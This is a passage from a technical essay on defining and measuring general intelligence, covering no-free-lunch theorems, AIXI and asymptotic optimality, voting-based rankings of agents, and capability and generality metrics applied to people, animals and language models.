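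The results for learning are better. Lattimore and Hutter first show that some learner has an error rate below 50 percent under a Solomonoff prior. They call this result "extremely weak", since the learner has already seen all but a fixed number of the labels. They then study a learner that picks the simplest labelling consistent with what it has seen. Suppose there are a million inputs that are easy to list, the true labelling has a complexity of 500 bits, and the learner sees a random tenth of the labels. If the constants in their bound are of the size they expect, the learner mislabels at most 1 or 2 percent of the remaining inputs. No computer can run this learner exactly, though compression software might approximate it.

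Random sampling matters a great deal here. In one example, the inputs are the 16 strings of four bits, from 0000 to 1111, and the label is the first bit. If a learner sees only the first eight strings, every label it sees is 0. The simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong about every remaining string. A random half of the strings would almost certainly have revealed the pattern. An agent can't count on a random sample, because what it sees depends on what it does, and AIXI with a dogmatic prior is stuck in much the same way as the learner that sees only 0 labels.

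### Does it follow that general intelligence is impossible?

Some people think the no-free-lunch theorems rule out general intelligence. *General intelligence test*, a forum post, cites them to claim that "Truly general intelligence is impossible", and Yann LeCun and co-authors have also appealed to them. The argument is that a generally intelligent agent would have to outperform others across all environments, that all environments count equally, and that the theorems show no agent can do this.

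The post defines "truly general" as able to perform well in every environment, and argues that a smarter being could always design an environment to penalise a particular algorithm. That is right, but it doesn't depend on a no-free-lunch theorem, and it rules out a kind of generality that few people were hoping for. The post acknowledges that people usually mean doing well in most or almost all environments, and it proposes its own definition, which is not acting stupidly in an unfamiliar environment. The Legg–Hutter score is a weighted average across environments, so an agent can score highly and still fail badly in some of them. When Hassabis called an architecture general, he meant that it could learn anything computable given enough time and data, which isn't a claim about average performance.

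Another forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, calls the theorems "uninteresting" because we only need intelligences that do well in most environments, or almost all. This reply works only if some environments count for more than others. Suppose a learner has to predict 100 unseen labels, each 0 or 1. Every learner gets at least 60 right on the same fraction of the possible labellings, which is less than 3 percent, so no learner does well in most environments if they all count equally.

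The crucial premise is therefore that all environments have equal weight. This can't hold for the Legg–Hutter environments. Even for a finite set, equal weights produce a tie only if the environments never repeat themselves or have some similar symmetry, as the example with two buttons shows.

*The Relativity of AGI* draws a different lesson, that an algorithm which does well on some tasks must do poorly on a complementary set. This makes the trade-off sound worse than it is. Suppose there are 200 inputs with two possible labels, and a learner sees the labels for half of them. It recognises a million regular patterns from that half and completes each one perfectly. Each pattern has a mirror image, with the same labels on the seen half and the opposite labels on the rest, so the learner gets every unseen label wrong on these million mirror images. On the other labellings, of which there are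 about 10^60, it averages 50 correct out of 100, the same as guessing. The learner's success is therefore offset only on labellings where a pattern holds for every input it has seen and reverses for every input it hasn't.

Two methods that tie on average can also differ in ways that someone might care about. Wolpert and Macready note that their theorem allows one method to beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose by a little on many others. A person who mainly fears disasters could have good reason to prefer the first method.

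The argument supports only the more modest claim that we must assume some distribution of tasks to call a learner general. *The Relativity of AGI* also makes this claim.

### The reply that the world is structured

The usual answer is that the real world isn't a uniform draw from all possible worlds. Goldblum and colleagues, in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases...* (2023), argue that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit that structure. As evidence, they say that incompressible data are extremely uncommon in practice, whereas a uniform draw would almost never produce compressible data. In any fixed programming language, fewer than one in a million strings of 1,000 bits has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself.

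Structure also reduces the number of examples a learner needs. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, extend the no-free-lunch theorem to data that aren't uniformly distributed and show that the number of examples needed for successful learning grows with the exponential of the data's Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. This exponential is a million for data spread evenly over a million cases, but only a thousand if the data fall evenly on a thousand of those cases.

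But knowing that structure exists isn't enough to identify which method exploits it. Wolpert and Macready insist that structure can justify a method only if someone knows the structure and builds it into the method. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) similarly argues that natural laws make some research strategies better than others, but that there is no reason to believe the strategy scientists have historically followed is one of the better ones.

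Experience doesn't settle whether the world is structured, because it covers only the cases already observed and the no-free-lunch theorems are about the others. This holds even though Rathmanner and Hutter are right that the futility of general learning "contradicts our experience".

### Why past success cannot justify the bias

Ebtekar and colleagues make this objection precise in their Corollary 2, which they call *meta-no-free-lunch*. It counters the idea that a learner could begin without any bias and pick one up from earlier problems. Suppose someone has watched a thousand lamps for three days each, and every lamp was in the same state on day 3 as on day 2. If all possible series of 1,001 lamp histories have equal weight, then among those that begin with the thousand observed histories, each of the eight possible histories is equally common for the next lamp. Predicting that its state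 on day 3 will match day 2 will still be right half the time.

With n inputs and k labels, there are k^n possible problems. The proof treats each of these problems as a single label and the series of problems as the function to learn. By the same counting argument as before, seeing some problems in the series gives no information about the next one.

The same limit applies to natural selection. In a toy model, each creature in an infinite population computes some function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same range. Each day the creatures receive a number, and only those that return the same number survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor gets those three right. But if the population started with all functions in equal proportions, only one survivor in 19 gets a new input right on the fourth day, the same proportion as before any selection.

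Real evolution did better, and Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that its starting point was already biased. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that simple circuits can compute would have been more common from the beginning. On this account, evolution built on a bias that came from physics and chemistry. In general, they propose preferring predictors that are accessible from one's information vantage point.

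Others hope it is enough to assume that the world is computable, which is how Everitt and colleagues defend the universal prior. Sterkenburg replies that this assumption is also a restriction, and a hard one to evaluate.

The meta-theorem is a mathematical analogue of David Hume's problem of induction. Both apply to every belief about what nobody has yet observed, so the meta-theorem gives no more reason to doubt general intelligence than to doubt that bread will be nourishing tomorrow. It shows that a bias towards regularity can't be derived from data alone, but the bias may still be correct. Someone measuring intelligence can reasonably assume that the world is regular, as scientists in every other field do.

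That still doesn't determine the weights. The functions x and x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) are both regular and have programs far shorter than most tables of 19 values. We need a standard of simplicity, and therefore a reference machine, to say that the first deserves more weight and how much more.

### Where a ranking comes from

The lamp example shows how this relates to the problem of choosing a machine. Suppose each of the eight histories has a weight of 10 percent, and the remaining 20 percent is split equally between 000 and 111, the two in which the lamp never changes. The learner that predicts that day 3 will match day 2 is now right 60 percent of the time, and the one that predicts the opposite is right 40 percent of the time. Both get 40 percentage points from the equal weights, because each is right about four histories, and the first learner gets all of the extra 20. If the extra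 weight goes instead to 010 and 101, the histories in which the lamp changes every day, the second learner leads by 60 to 40.

Any set of weights on these histories splits this way into an equal part and a remainder. The equal part adds the same amount to every learner's score, so the remainder alone determines the ranking. Wolpert and Macready describe this geometrically for search. A method's performance depends on how closely it aligns with the distribution of problems, and all methods have the same component in the direction that represents equal weights.

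In the Legg–Hutter score, the unequal weights come from the reference machine. Which of these two learners scores higher depends on whether the machine has a shorter program for "stay the same" or for "alternate". A critic who finds both kinds of machine arbitrary can't rank the learners by weighting all eight histories equally, because both would then score 50 percent, the same as a learner that guesses at random.

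## Comparing agents without weighting environments

Unequal weights on environments need a justification, and equal weights can make every agent tie, so it may seem better to compare agents without weights. One could call one agent better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment, treat each environment's ranking of the agents as a vote, or consider only whether an agent succeeds in the long run.

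### Better in every environment

One agent *dominates* another if its value is at least as high in every environment of some class and higher in at least one. It then has a higher average value under any prior that gives each of those environments a positive weight, just as a decathlete with better marks than a rival in all ten events wins under any points table that rewards better marks. An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no other agent dominates it.

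Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal among all computable environments, whichever universal prior it uses. Leike and Hutter later showed that every agent, including one that never does anything, is Pareto optimal in that class, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from other agents.

To prove it, suppose that some agent B dominates an agent A. Their values differ in at least one environment, so there must be a history that both agents would follow until some round k, when A presses left, say, and B presses right. We can then construct an environment that replays the observations and rewards from that history for the first k − 1 rounds, whatever the agent does. If the agent presses left in round k, it gets a reward of 1 in every round from then on, and otherwise it gets 0. Both agents reach round k with the same rewards, but A gets 1s from then on and B gets 0s. So A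 has the higher value in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that B dominates A.

Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy" environment because it favours A over its rival. If the two agents act alike for 100 rounds and the discount factor is 0.99, A's lead is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The environment is computable even if A is not, since a program for it needs to store only a finite list of observations and rewards and a single action. Leike extended the theorem to agents that randomise, using an environment that rewards an action that A takes more often than B does. Excluding complicated environments doesn't help much, because a buddy environment needs only a finite number of hidden states.

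Dominance ranks some agents when the class of environments is small enough. An example is the coin game with a discount factor of 0.99 and only two environments, one with fair coins and one with coins that land heads 90 percent of the time.

| Agent | Fair coins | Biased coins |
|---|---|---|
| Always guesses 1 | 0.500 | 0.180 |
| Always guesses 2 | 0.250 | 0.810 |
| Learns for ten rounds, then may switch from 1 to 2 | 0.495 | 0.743 |
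| Guesses at random | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Always guesses 0 | 0.250 | 0.010 |

The other four agents all dominate the agent that always guesses 0, and the learner dominates the random guesser. Five of the ten pairs therefore have the same order under any positive weights. In the remaining five pairs, neither agent dominates the other.

The learner almost dominates the agent that always guesses 1. It loses by 0.005 with fair coins, because 20 fair tosses give at least 15 heads about 2 percent of the time, and the learner then switches by mistake. The agent that always guesses 1 would rank higher only under a prior that puts more than 99 percent of its weight on fair coins. But dominance ignores the size of a loss, so it leaves the two agents unranked.

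If each of two agents has a higher value than the other in some environment, adding environments can't create an order between them. But adding environments can easily remove an order that already exists. Suppose a third version of the game uses coins with tails on both sides. The agent that always guesses 0 has a value of 1 there, the random guesser has 0.333, and the other three have 0. With this version included, none of the ten pairs of agents has an order. Dominance therefore needs no weights, but someone still has to choose the class of environments, and dominance ranks agents only if that class is narrow.

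### Letting environments vote

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, ranks agents by an imaginary election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more total reward in it, or for a tie. A lead of 10,000 counts no more than a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by pointing out that any environment has a counterpart whose rewards are all 10,000 times larger, so the size of a lead means little.

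Counting the votes is difficult because there are infinitely many environments, and each agent may get infinitely many votes. Even with finitely many environments, majorities can form a cycle. Suppose agents A, B and C finish in the order A, B, C in one environment, B, C, A in a second and C, A, B in a third. Then A beats B in two of the three environments, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two.

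Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows how general the problem is. It concerns rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. If the number of voters is finite, any such rule that respects unanimous preferences and compares two options only by how the voters rank those two must make one voter a dictator. Here the voters are environments, so a single environment would settle every comparison. Alexander shows that this would be a poor test, because for every agent, another agent could take the same actions in that environment while ignoring its observations, and the two would tie.

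With infinitely many voters, a dictator is no longer inevitable. The economists Kirman and Sondermann proved in 1972 that the rules which meet Arrow's conditions correspond to mathematical objects called ultrafilters. An *ultrafilter* says which sets of voters count as winning blocs, and it must satisfy four conditions:

- The empty set is not a winning bloc.
- Any set that contains a winning bloc is also a winning bloc.
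- The voters that two winning blocs have in common form a winning bloc.
- For every set of voters, either that set or the set of all other voters is a winning bloc.

The third condition prevents circular rankings. If A beats B in one winning bloc and B beats C in another, then A beats C in every environment that belongs to both. Those shared environments also form a winning bloc, so A ranks above C. With ordinary majorities, the overlap may be too small to be a majority. In the example with three environments, the majority for A over B and the majority for B over C share only one environment.

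An ultrafilter is *free* if no single voter is a winning bloc. Then no finite set of voters is one either, so an agent that leads in all but finitely many environments always wins. When each agent leads in infinitely many, the four conditions don't determine the winner. If A leads in the even-numbered environments on the list and B in the odd-numbered ones, one of these two sets must be a winning bloc, but it could be either.

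Fixing the list of environments and the ultrafilter gives a complete ranking without cycles, but only for deterministic agents and environments. Alexander proves several theorems about this ranking, including one about teams. In the simplest kind of team, the team acts as its first member if the first observation is an even number and as its second member if it is odd. If each member of one team ranks above its counterpart in another, the first team ranks above the second.

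An average does not always have this property. Suppose half the weight is on environments that start with an even number and half on those that start with an odd number. A has a value of 0.4 in the even environments and 0.9 in the odd ones, B has the reverse, and C has 0.5 in all of them. A and B both average 0.65 and beat C. But a team that acts as A on even numbers and as B on odd ones has a value of 0.4 everywhere, so a team of two Cs beats it. Alexander leaves open whether the Legg–Hutter score avoids such cases.

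A second theorem makes the voting rule look less attractive, because it implies that a team always ties with one of its own members. A team that acts as B on even numbers and as A on odd ones has a value of 0.9 everywhere. If the environments that start with an even number are a winning bloc, the team ties with B, although it does far better than B in all the others. If they aren't, it ties with A. A measure of general ability should give credit to an agent that combines the skills of two specialists, but this rule never ranks the team above both of them.

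Other theorems concern agents that quit, meaning they stop earning anything once their total reward reaches a target. Suppose no single reward is larger than 1, and B ties with a version of itself that quits at 10. Any agent that ranks above B can then quit at 11 and still rank above B. Quitting can raise an agent's rank if rewards can be negative, because an agent that quits keeps what it has, but not otherwise. Alexander takes this to show that the relative intelligence of two agents ought to depend on how much risk we are willing to accept.

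Choosing an ultrafilter is therefore much like choosing a universal machine. Alexander accepts that two ultrafilters can rank the same agents in opposite ways, and describes the ultrafilter as a "master-parameter" that hides many decisions, including how to treat risk and delay. If the list contains every computable environment, then for any two agents that earn different rewards somewhere, either can be ranked higher by some choice of ultrafilter. The first agent earns more in a buddy environment that gives a single reward in place of heaven, to keep the total finite. Changing what the agent observes after the decisive action gives infinitely many such environments, and the same construction gives infinitely many in which the second agent earns more. Any infinite set of environments is a winning bloc in some free ultrafilter.

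Choosing a free ultrafilter is in one respect worse than choosing a machine. Anyone can write down the eight instructions of BF, but logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and that nobody can give an explicit example of one. The ranking is therefore not definite, because nobody can state which ultrafilter it uses. Alexander suggests that this partly vindicates scholars who think intelligence can't be defined.

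### Success in the long run

Hassabis's idea of generality, that a system could learn anything computable given enough time, suggests a yes-or-no test instead of a ranking. An agent's *gap* is the difference between the best value available from its current position and its own value from there. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) calls an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* for a class of environments if its gap goes to zero in every environment in the class, and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if its average gap over all rounds so far goes to zero in every one. Where chance is involved, the convergence must occur with probability 1.

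For example, suppose one button always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and an agent presses the wrong one in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. With a discount factor of 0.99, its gap is at least 0.01 in each of those rounds, so the gap never converges to zero. But the agent makes only 20 mistakes in the first million rounds, and its average gap converges to zero.

AIXI fails both tests, whichever universal prior it uses. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the reason with a simpler agent that has two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives a reward of 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the second button always giving 0, 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start, and smaller probabilities to the change happening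 in later rounds. Its discount factor is 0.9.

Trying the second button at the start has an expected value of 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from never trying it. But suppose the agent tries it in round 100 and gets no reward. The probability that the button will ever give a reward is now 1/103, so another try is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, and the agent never presses it again. If the button starts giving rewards in round 1,000, the agent's gap is 1/2 from then on, even though it was right to stop given its beliefs.

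Orseau's theorem about AIXI, which Leike explains, uses an environment where exploring means walking down a corridor without rewards. The later the agent enters, the longer the corridor is. If AIXI kept entering, it would learn to expect almost nothing each time. But it never loses all confidence in the true environment, where staying outside earns a reward of 1/2 per round, so it must expect appreciably more from staying outside. AIXI therefore enters only a finite number of times, and never finds out if a large reward is added at the end of the corridor after its last visit.

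The remedy is for the agent to explore even when it doesn't expect exploring to increase its reward. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp calculates how much it could expect to learn over its *effective horizon*, which is the number of rounds that carry nearly all the weight of its future rewards. If that amount is above a threshold, the agent spends the whole horizon learning as much as it can. Otherwise it acts like AIXI for one round. The threshold falls towards zero, so the agent's beliefs about every course of action eventually become accurate. With a suitable prior there is only a finite amount to learn, so exploration also becomes rarer.

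Thompson sampling, which follows the best strategy for a randomly drawn environment, achieves this differently. Some of the environments it might draw overestimate the reward available in the true one. Acting on them exposes the mistake, so they lose weight. Acting on environments that underestimate the reward may teach the agent nothing. But the agent sometimes draws the true environment or one much like it, and then gets more reward than the pessimistic ones predicted, so they lose weight too. This intuition is easy to turn into a proof only if the environments involve no chance. Leike's proof that the expected gap goes to zero also covers environments with chance, using a different, statistical argument. Even so, in some environments the agent never stops making occasional detours that reduce its reward.

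Strong asymptotic optimality looked impossible for several years. Lattimore and Hutter had proved that no agent achieves it under any computable way of discounting, and Leike and Hutter listed it as impossible in 2015. The proof starts with an environment where pressing "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and pressing "down" gives nothing. If an agent's gap goes to zero there, it must eventually stop making long runs of "down" presses. It will then miss the reward in a second environment that looks the same until a long enough run of "down" presses, after which it gives a reward of 1 forever.

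As Leike later stressed, this holds only for deterministic agents. A deterministic agent must either stop exploring or keep making definite mistakes. An agent that randomises can explore with probability 1/t in round t. This probability and the loss it causes both go to zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the agent never stops exploring.

Two related results also apply only to deterministic agents. No computable deterministic agent is even weakly asymptotically optimal, because an environment can calculate the agent's next action and reward only the other actions. No deterministic agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows in proportion to its age, because each exploration then uses up a fixed share of its life. Lattimore and Hutter note that the first result does not rule out computable agents that randomise.

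*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes Inq, an agent that uses randomisation. In every round, Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, each planned to teach it as much as possible. It takes the next step of an expedition with a probability proportional to the expected information, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m + 1)), and otherwise acts like AIXI. An expedition of length m could have begun in any of m rounds, so the limits add up to 1/(m(m + 1)) for that length and to 1 over all lengths.

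| Agent | When it explores | Gap in every computable environment | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | When it expects exploring to pay | Can stay at 1/2 | |
| BayesExp | When it could learn more than a falling threshold | Average goes to zero | Effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | When the environment it draws calls for it | Expected gap goes to zero | None on discounting |
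| Inq | At random, more often when there is more to learn | Goes to zero | Effective horizon stays bounded |

These guarantees don't depend on the universal machine, but they apply only in the limit. An agent that does nothing for a billion rounds and then behaves like Inq is also strongly asymptotically optimal. The property therefore can't rank this agent against Inq or predict how either would do in a test of any fixed length.

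### The danger of exploring enough

An agent in a trap has a gap of zero, because nothing better is available to it. In their later paper, Cohen and colleagues prove that this is more than an oddity of the definition. If the true environment doesn't let the agent get close to the maximum value, then for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or, as they put it, "incapacitated".

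Their proof first shows that such an agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it tries a certain plan only five times in one of these situations. Another computable environment is identical to the true one until the sixth try, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes the sixth try, so it can't tell the two environments apart. In the second, its gap never goes to zero, so it isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. If one of the plans it must keep trying has a 1 percent chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 1,000 tries is about 4 in 100,000.

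A slightly weaker version holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all try everything in this sense, even without the assumption about the maximum value. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out, but he thought it unlikely and never tested it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump.

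Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes, it did better than both the asymptotically optimal agents and its mentor. But Mentee is not guaranteed to do as well as possible in every environment. Its guarantee depends on who the mentor is, and the designer has to trust the mentor not to cause a disaster.

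### Environments without traps

Comparing agents without weighting environments is much more promising if agents can recover from every mistake. One can then measure an agent's *regret*, the total reward it has lost by not following the best policy from the start. If there may be traps, which are mistakes an agent can't undo, no agent can guarantee low regret, because it may have to choose between permanently high and permanently low reward before it has any evidence about which action leads to which.

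Leike calls an environment *recoverable* if an agent that has behaved badly can switch to the best policy and the value it has lost shrinks towards zero as time goes on. Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discounting. Suppose recovering from a mistake takes 50 rounds without reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, those rounds carry 39 percent of the weight of the agent's future, whether the mistake happens in round 100 or round 1,000,000. If the effective horizon grows, the same 50 rounds eventually carry almost no weight. In recoverable environments, any agent whose expected gap goes to zero also has an average regret per round that goes to zero, provided its horizon grows more slowly than its age and later rewards never count for more than earlier ones. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) includes this result for Thompson sampling.

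Hutter considered environments with a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from any other. Even an agent that explores only when it expects to gain is strongly asymptotically optimal in these environments if its prior covers only them and its effective horizon grows without limit. It can explore the whole environment in a fixed number of rounds, which become a negligible part of its horizon. If the horizon is bounded, a dogmatic prior can still stop the agent from exploring.

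This class also has guarantees for finite times. Leike cites an algorithm whose regret after t rounds is at most about dS√(At), ignoring constants and logarithms, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and d is the average number of rounds needed to get from one state to another. With 10 states, 4 actions and d = 5, the average loss per round is at most about 100/√t, or 0.1 after a million rounds. The bound holds in every environment of that size, so one can compare algorithms by their worst losses without weighting the environments. But with a million states, the bound isn't useful until about 10^14 rounds have passed.

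Much of reinforcement learning assumes that there are no traps. Cohen and colleagues warn that this is more dangerous than most simplifying assumptions. An algorithm designed for noise that follows a bell curve often does only slightly worse when real noise has a different shape, but one designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them, because it wasn't designed to avoid irreversible mistakes.

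## Capability and generality as separate measures

Every measure so far treats general intelligence as one quantity, so an agent that solves a few very hard problems is ranked on the same scale as one that solves many easy ones. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) splits this quantity in two. *Capability* is roughly how far up a scale of difficulty an agent gets, and *generality* is how consistently it solves the tasks below that point. These measures don't require weighting each environment, but they do need a *difficulty function*, which assigns each task a number for how hard it is.

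Low variance in an agent's scores across tasks does not work as a measure of generality, as Hernández-Orallo (2019) explained in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*. Doubling an agent's scores from 3, 3, 2 and 3 to 6, 6, 4 and 6 quadruples their variance. And if each task is pass or fail, an agent that passes a share p of them has a variance of p(1 − p), which depends only on its average. In an example from the 2021 paper, two agents each pass 15 of 24 items, so their variances are the same. One does well on the easy items and badly on the hard ones. The other is equally patchy at every difficulty and fails everything in one of four subject areas.

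### Success plotted against difficulty

An *agent characteristic curve* plots an agent's average success ψ(h), from 0 to 1, on tasks of difficulty h. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

The definition of generality also uses M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh, which is larger if the agent's successes lie at higher difficulties. The *spread* is

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

and generality is 1/S. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond has M = Ψ²/2, the lowest possible for its capability, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. Replacing easy successes with hard ones, while keeping the area the same, increases the spread.

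For example, suppose difficulties run from 0 to 10.

| Agent | Capability | M | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5 and nothing beyond | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| Solves half the tasks at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Solves nothing up to 5 and everything beyond | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

The last column adjusts for the range of difficulties, so that the most general curve for a given capability gets 1, a flat curve gets 0 and the least general gets −1. (The published formula would take the square root of a negative number for any curve more general than a flat one. It works if one takes the root of the absolute value and then restores the sign.)

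Someone who knows the first agent's capability and a task's difficulty can predict whether the agent will solve it, but knowing the difficulty doesn't help predict whether the second agent will. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also note that if two agents are both perfectly general, the more capable one solves every task the other solves. It therefore dominates the other in the sense of the previous section, and no weighting of tasks can reverse their order. But Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. So two agents whose values differ somewhere in that class can't both be perfectly general across it, whatever difficulty function is used.

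Generality does not measure how much an agent can do. An agent that solves the most trivial tasks and no others is perfectly general. The curve also doesn't show which tasks an agent solves at each level. The second agent in the table might have a 50% chance of solving every task, or it might solve every problem about numbers and none about words. It would be a specialist in the usual sense only in the latter case, but its spread is 5 either way.

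### People, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measures to a wide range of existing and new test results. These are some of them.

| Test | Subjects | Source of difficulty | Mean normalised generality | Correlation of generality with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Search effort | 0.41 | 0.32 |
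| Object recognition | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | Number of odours | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | Subjects' own results | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Atari video games | 23 AI systems and a human reference | Subjects' own results | 0.83 | −0.17 |

Two of the letter-series programs, which look for arithmetic progressions, had high capabilities, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most people. They solved some difficult arithmetic progressions but missed easy series that followed a different pattern. The rats did almost as well with many odours to remember as with few, which casts doubt on the usual assumption that their memory works up to a fixed limit and then fails.

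The correlation of 0.92 for object recognition is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only eight groups, one pooling 1,472 people and another pooling five monkeys, and from a narrow range of difficulties. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suspect that the set-up may have produced it. The high generality in the last two rows is also partly due to the method. If a task counts as hard because the subjects did badly on it, their success will tend to fall as difficulty rises.

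Generality in this sense differs from the *g* factor, which describes how test scores correlate across a population. In the maze data, no single factor explained more than 12.3 percent of the variance, yet some individuals were very general. Conversely, a population with a strong *g* factor can include a few extreme specialists.

Spearman's work on *g* suggested that people become less general as they become more able, because the average correlation between tests was 0.78 in a group of low ability but 0.47 in a group of normal ability. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in individuals' curves and mostly found none. The clearest exception was a correlation of −0.32 between capability and generality among 419 programs that classify iris flowers, and it disappeared under a different measure of difficulty. This suggests that an individual agent can become more capable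 without becoming less general, but it doesn't refute Spearman, whose finding was about correlations across people.

### Language models

The AI systems in the 2021 study were mostly game players and classifiers built for one kind of problem. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, applied characteristic curves to 15 language models, the most accurate of which was OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. They replaced the single difficulty scale with 18, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and how unusual a question is. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, using written guidelines. As in 2021, a model's ability on a scale is the area under its curve, but they don't combine the 18 abilities into one score for generality.

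The scales help explain seemingly contradictory results. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scores 90.5 percent on one mathematics benchmark and 13.3 percent on another, although both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning are between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical question in the first benchmark demands levels of 2, 1 and 0, while the second has questions at levels 4 and 5.

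Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the scales predict success on new questions. For each language model, they trained a simple predictor on that model's past results, using each question's 18 ratings and an estimate of how hard its answer is to guess. They then measured how often the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the model had answered correctly than to one it had got wrong. It did so about 81 percent of the time on tasks left out of the training data, and about 75 percent of the time on whole benchmarks left out. Chance would be 50 percent, and so would using the model's average score, which is the same for every question. This is much better evidence of an informative measure than any available for the Legg–Hutter score, but it supports a set of difficulty scales, not a single number for general intelligence.

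The scales also didn't go high enough for the best models. The rubrics stop at level 5. Few questions were that hard, and the strongest models solved many of them. To complete each curve, Zhou and colleagues assumed that success falls to zero by level 20 and gave that imaginary point half the total weight in the fit. Ability estimates above 5 therefore depend partly on this assumption, and measuring today's models, which are much stronger than o1, would require harder questions.

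Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues argue in a 2025 preprint that ability, unlike average performance, doesn't depend on the mix of tasks. Their example is Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which gets 62 percent on 3,785 science questions and has an ability of 4.3. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would lower its average to below 40 percent, but its success rate at each difficulty level and its ability would stay the same.

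### Keeping generality and dropping intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose to stop evaluating intelligence altogether. They distinguish three assumptions behind such evaluations: that systems should do well on many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks is enough to test this (stability), and that a hidden trait called intelligence explains the results (realism). They keep only generality. As evidence, they show that models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, don't track how people rate those models' answers.

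The 2021 definitions measure breadth without assuming a hidden trait, because they use only observed successes and difficulties. A common trait could still exist, and assuming one could still help with prediction.

Their own definition of generality has more serious problems. They first define it as average performance over a distribution of tasks. They then argue that no measure which depends only on the average is adequate, because one agent may fail on trivial tasks and another with the same average only on the hardest. That argument rules out their first definition. Their second definition is 1/S, which they attribute to the 2021 paper, but they calculate the spread differently:

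S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the agent solves. This measures how far the agent's successes lie from their own average, wherever that average is.

| Agent | Capability | Spread, 2021 formula | Spread, Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves only tasks from 0 to 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.23 |
| Solves only tasks from 5 to 10 | 5 | 7.07 | 3.23 |
| Solves only tasks from 9 to 10 | 1 | 4.24 | 0.29 |

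The new formula can't distinguish an agent that solves every easy task from one that fails them all. It also ranks the agent in the last row as the most general of the three, though that agent solves only the hardest tenth of the range. Dhar and colleagues say that a small spread means success on the easier tasks, which is true of the original formula but not of theirs.

They also claim that the measure is "stable under distributional shift", meaning that it doesn't change when the tasks do. This is only partly true, even with the original formula. As with Llama's science questions, adding more hard tasks of the same kind doesn't change the curve. But each point on the curve is an average over the tasks at that level, so it changes if the mix within a level changes. For example, the agent that solves every problem about numbers and none about words has a spread of 5 if half the problems at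 each level are about numbers and half are about words. If all the problems up to difficulty 5 are about numbers and all the harder ones are about words, its spread is 0 and it counts as perfectly general. If the order is reversed, its spread is 7.07. The agent's behaviour and its capability of 5 are the same in all three cases.

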